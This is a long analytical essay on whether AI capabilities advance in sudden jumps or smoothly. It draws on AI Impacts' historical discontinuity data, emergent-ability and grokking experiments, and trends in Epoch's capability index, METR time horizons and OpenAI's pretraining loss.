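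The 1919 flight is a different kind of case, because the jump came from planes' greater range rather than a sudden gain in their speed. Ocean liners had been gaining roughly 0.2 knots a year when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber at 106 knots, about four times the liners' record. AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the previous rate. But the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already do about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. It couldn't fly more than a few hundred feet. By the time a plane could fly the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross nonstop, designers had been making planes faster for 16 years, and the first crossing added all of that progress to the transatlantic record at once.

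Missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must reach around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to do so was bound to beat planes' speed by the equivalent of centuries of progress. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this. A jump on the measure people care about may therefore be predictable well in advance from another measure.

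Chess programs have improved fairly steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 on a list kept by a Swedish association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The rating rose in nearly a straight line, even though computers overtook people during this period. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The most noticeable departure from the trend, in 2008, amounted to four years' worth of progress by the study's estimate. It was partly an artefact, because the association moved some programs to much faster computers just as a stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead.

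### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls "features", which are measures other than the main point of what people were doing. The size of a ship is a feature, while the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is close to the purpose of a cotton gin. The 16 trends in product features had an average of two large jumps each, including unclear ones, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.3. The six trends close to a product's main purpose had no large jumps. Neither did the three measures of value for money, though Grace warns that these were especially hard to measure and that some jumps could have been missed.

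Some of the record-breakers were impressive in one respect and poor in almost every other. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but its payload was small and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. Such a gun may have been feasible long before anyone wanted one. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds.

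Jumps also seem to be rarer where people compete hard. From 1841 to 1909, passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the record jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress only once. AI Impacts takes this as weak support for the idea that jumps happen where people aren't trying hard, which is what we would expect from Christiano's argument about crowded fields.

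Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect fast progress to continue rather than return to its earlier rate.

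A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in syphilis cases or deaths in the United States, partly because an earlier drug seems to have worked about as well for people who could tolerate it. The clearest effect of the printing press was to speed up the growth of book production, from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

### From a base rate to a probability for AI

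A base rate is how often something happens across a whole class of cases, before considering what is special about any one of them. AI Impacts starts from the base rate of jumps in technology, then asks whether any argument about AI should raise it. But several different base rates can be calculated from the historical cases it uses.

The obvious measure is the number of jumps per year. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which gives about a 2 percent chance of one in 20 years. AI Impacts also pooled all the years of all the trends, many of them ancient and badly recorded, and found a rate of only 0.02 percent a year, or at most a 0.4 percent chance over 20 years.

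The chance of a jump may depend on how much progress AI makes rather than how much time passes, though. If so, AI has about a 14 percent chance of passing any given level in a large, clear jump, because such jumps made up an average of 14 percent of the total progress in a trend. Counting new data points gives a similar answer. Such jumps made up 1.4 percent of them, so a run of ten has about a 13 percent chance of containing one. These higher figures seem more suitable for AI, which advances a lot in a few years, but the same records support estimates from under half a percent to 14 percent.

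All of these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. However, the group had verified only about five examples when it described the base rate as extremely low on its page about the likelihood of a jump around AGI. After the full count, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The base rate is therefore weaker evidence against a jump in AI than the older page suggests.

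Gaps in old records can make steady progress look like a leap. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but perhaps only because nobody has found records of the gins in between.

The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

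Whether a technology counts as having jumped also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for a short message, but a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Measuring jumps in years of progress creates a further problem for AI. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold gain, and a hundred-year jump would multiply it by a number with 31 digits, which we could rule out without historical evidence. A three-year jump would be an eightfold gain all at once, which might matter enormously, but the study wouldn't count it. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weaker evidence against important jumps in AI than it seems.

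### Does AI belong with these technologies?

In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to treating smooth progress as the default. He thought gradualists were picturing mature manufacturing industries, where many competitors each add small improvements, and then finding reasons to set aside every case that didn't fit. He preferred to compare AI to the Wright brothers' plane, the first nuclear reactor or Bitcoin. He said that no digital currency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions had launched a year earlier.

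The AI Impacts study partly meets this objection, since it looked for jumps instead of assuming that progress was smooth. It also gives his examples mixed support. Nuclear weapons did jump, but the Wright brothers' plane was the kind of weak early version that gradualists expect. It was slow and flew a few hundred feet, and it took 16 more years before a plane could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Flight speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years' progress, which was a jump of 19 years.

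Christiano's case for comparing AI to a crowded industry depends on how much money is invested in AI. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion of research over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, a condition people can check.

The study covers only two trends in AI: progress in chess and the error rate in an image-labeling contest. AlexNet, the neural network that made a famous advance in that contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the previous trend, but that trend was only two years long. Neither chess nor image labeling had a jump of ten years, but two trends are too few to show much about how often AI progress jumps.

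Byrnes's list of simple inventions that came late, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), includes an example from science. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Bitcoin also fits the list well because, as *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011) argues, everything it needed had been available for many years.

But an invention can come late without causing a jump. The same essay describes Bitcoin as taking over a niche and then improving gradually, and wheels on suitcases don't seem to have put any important measure decades ahead. Of the inventions on Byrnes's list, only nuclear chain reactions led to one of the ten large, clear jumps. Byrnes admits that they could hardly have come earlier, because physicists didn't yet understand the nucleus. He answers that some missing piece of understanding may be delaying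 brain-like AGI in the same way.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests how a late discovery can lead to a jump. Physicists began to think such weapons were plausible only around 1939, and Grace notes that they were already worth a huge effort by then. Within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 percent of a year's national output on them. If researchers found a missing insight about intelligence now, companies could also put enormous resources into it immediately.

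Superconductors are perhaps the closest match to what Byrnes expects, but they also support his critics. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 two researchers tried an unusual class of ceramics and found one that worked at around that limit. This was surprising given the theory, but not far above the trend in record temperatures. The next year a related material worked at over 90 kelvin. A weaker version did come first, but it gave only about a year's warning.

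## What training experiments show about sudden abilities

The historical record contains few trends in AI, but researchers can produce their own by training the same kind of model at many sizes and giving each one the same tests to see whether ability rises steadily or all at once. They can also save copies of one model throughout its training to see when it learns something. Some of the sudden changes they have found are real, while others come from the scoring method.

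### Abilities that appear with scale

Pretraining loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers use larger models, more text and more computation, but scores on particular tasks are often less regular. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in which small models failed completely and large ones succeeded. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

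Arithmetic is the best-known example. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, scores stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several factors of ten, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

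Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the model's basic design and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. So if every model so far has failed at a task, that is weak evidence that success requires a new idea, even when experts think it does.

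These results worried people because a model might acquire a dangerous ability that no smaller model had shown. But the graphs plot ability against computation rather than time. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap between two models on a graph represents about 17 months. When scores start from zero, a jump also can't be compared with an earlier rate of improvement, though a finer measure might reveal one.

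### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

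| Chance that each token is right | Average number of right tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The strict score hardly changes when a model goes from five right tokens to seven, but it rises from poor to excellent between eight and nearly ten. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets 0.1 percent of whole answers right will score zero on a hundred questions about nine times out of ten, so it will appear to have no ability at all. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't really true, but it still gives roughly the right shape.

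Schaeffer and his co-authors tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the whole answer had to be right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need correcting, the models improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance at getting the whole answer right. The models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the results couldn't show what happened in the 26-fold gap between the two largest.

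Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the abilities that people had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the cases used one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the right option the highest probability. The tests, about 40 scoring rules and ten families of models can be combined in nearly 90,000 ways, so some jumps would appear by chance. The researchers also made simple image-recognition networks appear to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

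Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that this was the whole explanation, because many of their examples were multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer that one mistake could make wrong. Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, however. If the probability of the right option rises from 10 to 45 percent, the model still gets no credit if it gives another option 50 percent. Schaeffer's group therefore rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

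The Brier score can mislead in the other direction. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random gets an average score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75, and lower is better. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in both languages), models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, which roughly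 means giving the right token a probability of 11 percent. On the two exams, the Brier score improved before then but was no better than 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability, and the probability of the right option also stayed at chance. So some abilities begin abruptly even when the measure is continuous.

Once the loss fell below 2.2, however, scores on these four sets climbed gradually. In this case, what looked like a sudden jump in ability was a change from no progress to steady progress.

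A jump that depends on strict scoring can still matter, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A computer program with one bad line, for example, may not run at all. As with the boats that could suddenly reach the next island, the change in what people can do is real, but a finer measure would have shown that it was approaching.

The word "emergent" adds to the confusion because philosophers often use it for properties that a whole has and its parts lack. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that language models' abilities are emergent in this sense and that the dispute over scoring misses the point. He may be right, but an ability that only the whole network has can still grow smoothly.

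### Skills that networks learn abruptly

Other experiments test for sudden changes in one network as it trains. One example is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues discovered in networks trained on small, artificial datasets (*Grokking*, 2022). A typical task is to fill in a table of arithmetic with remainders after seeing only some of the entries. The network soon memorises the entries it sees but does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues long after that point, it can go from chance to perfect answers on entries it has never seen. Its score on the training data can't be used to predict this jump, because that score was already perfect.

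Grokking seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the training. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced the delay to the overall size of a network's parameters. When they are too large, the network can fit its training data but handles new data badly, and training may take a long time to shrink them. Using this idea, the researchers produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the kind of artificial task where it was first seen. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found it in linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics. Language models usually learn from so much varied text that they can't memorise most of it, so they are seldom in the same position as these small networks. Grokking is good evidence that steady training can have a sudden result, but not that large models often learn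 this way.

Induction heads are an example closer to ordinary language models. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information forward from some earlier tokens. Two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated pattern. For example, a text might contain "Ada Okafor" and later "Ada" again. The first head has stored with each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as having followed "Ada". The second head, the induction head, finds the token with that record and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This works even for names and patterns that are new to the model, and it is part of how models learn from examples in their instructions.

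*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the amount by which earlier text reduced the models' loss rose sharply, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. This means that earlier text went from raising the probability of the right token by less than 16 percent to raising it by about 49 percent.

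*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention patterns cause sudden gains. The researchers used Pythia, a public family of small models with copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a string of digits that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the right digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually less than 1 percent of the training run later. The researchers then took the last copy that couldn't do the task and gave 16 of its attention heads the patterns they would have in the next copy. They changed nothing else, and most of the missing ability appeared. A strict scoring rule can't explain the jump, because they measured probability.

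The total loss can still fall smoothly because it is an average over every kind of token. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 3 to 0.5. The total loss falls by only 0.00025. If the model learns a thousand such skills at different times, the total loss falls by 0.25 in steps far too small to see on a graph.

Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network on a much simpler task, with few enough things to learn that the separate steps were visible. The network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each determined by a different set of three input bits. The total loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned which input bits determined one of the outputs. Eric Michaud and colleagues have suggested that predicting ordinary text also requires many separate skills. If so, a task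 that needs several of them could stay out of reach until the model learns the last one.

Models can learn individual skills suddenly and still progress smoothly overall, but only if no single skill matters too much. Induction is the closest to an exception because it is useful in almost any text. Models also learn it very early. Some models now train on trillions of tokens, so a change after 5 billion comes in the first fraction of a percent of training, long before anyone uses the model. Someone who expects a jump could argue that models will suddenly learn an equally general skill at a scale nobody has reached. The experiments don't rule this out, but they haven't found such a skill.

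### The role of luck

Researchers usually train just one model of each size, because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well, others failed, and few fell in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded grew gradually.

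Someone who trains only one model at each size could mistake a gradual rise in the chance of success for a sudden leap. Suppose, for example, that a successful model scores 90, a failed one scores 5, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average score rises smoothly from 13.5 to 81.5. But each model scores either 5 or 90, so a graph with one model per size will probably show a leap somewhere, and training with different random seeds might move it to a different size.

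The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous one, so Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover this case. There was also a real threshold at three layers. Models with fewer layers never managed the longer sums, and successes appeared suddenly at three. But most three-layer models still failed, so someone who looked only at typical results would have placed the threshold too high.

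The same thing happened with language models. The team took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained 80 copies on news mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the text, most copies of the smaller, half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't give answers in the required form. At 10 percent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 percent they all reached roughly chance level or better. A model three times as large reliably reached that level at only 10 percent. The skill is modest and the training artificial, so it is hard to say how much luck matters for the largest models. If luck does matter, a company that trains its biggest model only once can't be sure whether that model will gain a skill, even if the chance of success rises smoothly.

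### Predicting an ability before it appears

The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found offers one way to predict abilities. In their experiments, models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. A developer who can predict the next model's loss can therefore predict roughly how well it will do, but only if the developer already knows the threshold from earlier models. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so the threshold for another company's models may be different.

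Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that still lacked it. They found that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They fine-tuned partly trained models on different numbers of examples and measured how this changed the loss at which the ability appeared. They then extrapolated to the handful of examples a user might put in an ordinary prompt, to forecast the loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

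The researchers made the forecasts with models of 3 billion parameters and checked them against models of 7 and 13 billion. For MMLU and a set of math word problems, the method could forecast the results of models trained with about four times as much computation. For tests of common sense and grammar, the limit was about twice as much. If computation grows fivefold a year, that gives ten or eleven months' warning in the first case and five or six in the second. Training methods also improve, so the warning would be shorter in practice, by about 40 percent if they become three times as efficient each year.

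Forecasting is much easier once an ability has begun to appear. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted later improvement across a thousandfold increase in computation, which would take more than four years at the same fivefold yearly rate. Their own method also requires someone to think of the ability and collect examples, so it can't predict one that nobody has thought to test.

Another approach is to look inside the model for the parts that a skill requires. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The attention head that marks each token with the one before it formed first, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction. The median warning time was about 15 percent of the training run. But when Howe used an artificial language that made this head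 useful for other reasons, the head gave a false alarm in all ten models that he had prevented from learning induction. A stricter signal, which combined several parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. This kind of forecast is promising for skills that researchers already understand, but they don't understand most of what large models can do.

### When the recipe changes

Most of these experiments vary the size of the model, the amount of text or the random seed while keeping the design and training method the same. AI developers also change the design and training method, which can produce a jump that researchers could not predict from any graph of performance against scale.

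Bengio and colleagues report that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Writing out the steps lets a model do more computation before it answers, and each step, such as adding two digits and a carry, is easier than producing the whole sum at once. By the earlier arithmetic, a method that raises the chance of getting each of ten tokens right from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the chance of a fully correct answer from about 0.001 to about 0.9.

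Experiments that Wei and colleagues collected suggest how much such a change can matter. Without written steps, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters before it could add four- and five-digit numbers with any success. When other researchers trained LaMDA models to write out their working, this began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. That is a more than 4,000-fold difference in size, though the comparison is loose because the LaMDA models were trained specifically on addition, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt.

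A new method may also need a certain scale before it works. Step-by-step prompting helped LaMDA with mathematical word problems only at 68 billion parameters. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at following new instructions, but helped at 68 billion. Another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. If people discover a method after models are large enough for it, all of those models can improve at once, without new pretraining.

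A network's design can also affect whether it learns abruptly. In the 16-bit task, Baherwani and colleagues found that when they nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the long plateaus and sudden drops disappeared and the network learned the task almost immediately. A different design, which mixes information between tokens without attention, learned the right pattern about ten times as well as the usual one. These results come from a single artificial task, but they suggest that some abrupt learning is due to weaknesses in today's designs rather than to the skill being learned.

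Byrnes's brain-like AGI would be a far larger change of recipe than any of these, so neither smooth scaling in language models nor grokking in a small network is much evidence about whether the jump he expects will happen. Gradualists can reply that developers change their recipes all the time and that most changes bring only modest gains. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed can't settle this disagreement. The models that companies build are a better guide, because each new one combines greater scale with any improvements its developers have found.

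## What the records of released and internal models show

Three measures cover enough models over enough years to show how steadily AI has improved. One combines results from many benchmarks, another tracks the length of tasks models can complete, and the third is pretraining loss. Progress on all three has sped up since 2024, though not at the same time, and much of the dispute is over whether these changes were jumps, changes of slope or measurement artifacts.

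### Combining many benchmarks

No single test can measure AI progress for long, because questions that separated the models of 2022 are too easy for today's leading models, and questions hard enough for today's models would have given every 2022 model a score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by linking tests that have some models in common. If two models took one test, and one of them also took a harder test with a third model, all three can be placed on the same scale.

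Each model gets a number for its ability. Each test gets a number for its difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores, using a formula of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty and a is its sharpness. If a is 1, a model should score 50 percent when its ability equals the test's difficulty, 73 percent when its ability is one unit higher and 88 percent when it is two units higher. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

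For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 that had set a new record. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards. The second rate was probably between 1.3 and 3.1 times the first, so it is fairly certain that progress sped up, but uncertain by how much.

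The usual explanation for the faster rise is reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the lines met. The gap may come from Epoch AI's method, which required the two lines to join and so could not show a jump. If the index had jumped by 3 points in September and then risen at the faster rate, lines forced to join would have met about five months too early, in April.

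A second study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump above the other line and rose two to three times as fast.

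The jump from o1-preview to o1 was small by historical standards. In Epoch AI's earlier data, o1-preview scored 135.2 points and o1 scored 142.3 three months later. At the old rate, that gain would have taken ten months, so the jump was about seven months by AI Impacts' method. Both scores are uncertain by several points.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem, with no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't used reinforcement learning to train models for work under such tight limits. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from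 before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted the other three measures well. One of them was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, as the feedback model does when returns to research are high enough. So we can't yet tell from the record whether the slope changed once or this is the early part of runaway growth.

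A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration. A sharp bend is harder to explain this way, because any smooth stretching changes the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. But 17 data points are too few to show whether the trend bent sharply or curved gradually.

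### One company at a time

An industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier trend until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. OpenAI's speed-up put it in the lead and Anthropic's later one let it catch up, so the industry's leading edge didn't double its speed twice.

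People credit the first change to reasoning models, but many credit the second to AI agents that help Anthropic's staff write code, which would make it an early case of feedback from AI research. nostalgebraist asks why the second shouldn't be the same change as the first, arriving later at another company. That explanation is simpler, since the two changes look alike and no one thinks coding agents caused the first.

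METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has seen more of the evidence than anyone else outside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

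The assessment did include a graph of Anthropic's released and internal models on the company's own version of the index, with a recent trend of 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways and agreed with METR that a jump alone couldn't explain the points. But dprkay found that the points also fitted a jump when Claude Mythos, a larger family of models that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Even with a company's internal models included, there can be too few points to distinguish a jump from a change of slope.

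Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's also measure slightly different things. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks that take many steps, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Coding is probably the more relevant skill, as Todd argues, if the concern is feedback from AI research. A speed-up on only one index could therefore be real and important but not general.

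### How long a task can AI complete?

Time horizons have a more natural unit, which is the time a task takes a skilled person. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. In the figures Epoch AI used, it was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, five minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

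METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth each year. After METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth each year. The estimate is about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together and three months for models from 2025 alone.

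The essay predicted that this pace wouldn't last, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base and couldn't continue once it took up a large share of their computing power. But two years of doubling every three and a half months would still make horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, putting them two years ahead of it. A temporary speedup can therefore put AI as far ahead as a two-year jump would.

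The choice of a 50 percent success rate may also affect how smooth progress looks. One reader of the essay pointed out that at 80 percent, the horizon for the same models seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as reinforcement learning grew, and return to its earlier slope after o3.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans is an equal increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without that assumption. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

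This is a good reason not to read a doubling time as a rate of growth in ability, but it doesn't account for the speed-up. The leading models' time horizon rose from about 5 minutes to a little over 20 between March 2023 and September 2024, entirely within the easy range. The rise from there to five hours took 14 months, and most of it was in the harder range. Adjusting for difficulty should therefore make progress before reasoning models look slower and progress since then look faster.

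The human times are uncertain too, because METR sometimes has only a few successful attempts at a task, or none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If people actually take twice as long on every task, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by using more skilled people for its harder tasks, for instance, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

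A larger worry is that tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring are unlike most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself found that software maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a popular test's automatic checks.

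A constant gap between tests and real work wouldn't change the doubling time. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on the benchmark trend. If so, progress in useful work has been smoother, or at least slower, than the best-known graph of AI progress suggests.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure precisely. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, but the plausible range ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, which is more than three doublings. With ranges this wide, a jump equal to several months of progress could easily go unnoticed. METR has since added its own broader index, the METR Capability Index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult.

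### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Loss avoids some of these problems, because measuring it doesn't run out of hard questions or require timing people at work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that loss is also closer to the source of progress. He thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's own record on November 22, 2026, so that companies could begin to agree on shared limits.

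The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to the models' losses on this sample. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

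These numbers look small because the loss is a logarithm. A fall of 0.022 means the model gives the right token about 2 percent more probability on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17 percent more. The loss hardly changed for most of the period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The improvement began with GPT-5.3 and was very large by GPT-6.2.

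At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.078 in half a year, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate. The table shows the two fitted lines from the break onward.

| Months since the break | Total fall in loss | Equivalent progress at the old rate | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 2 | 0.026 | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 | 0.039 | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
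| 6 | 0.078 | 3.5 years | 3.0 years |
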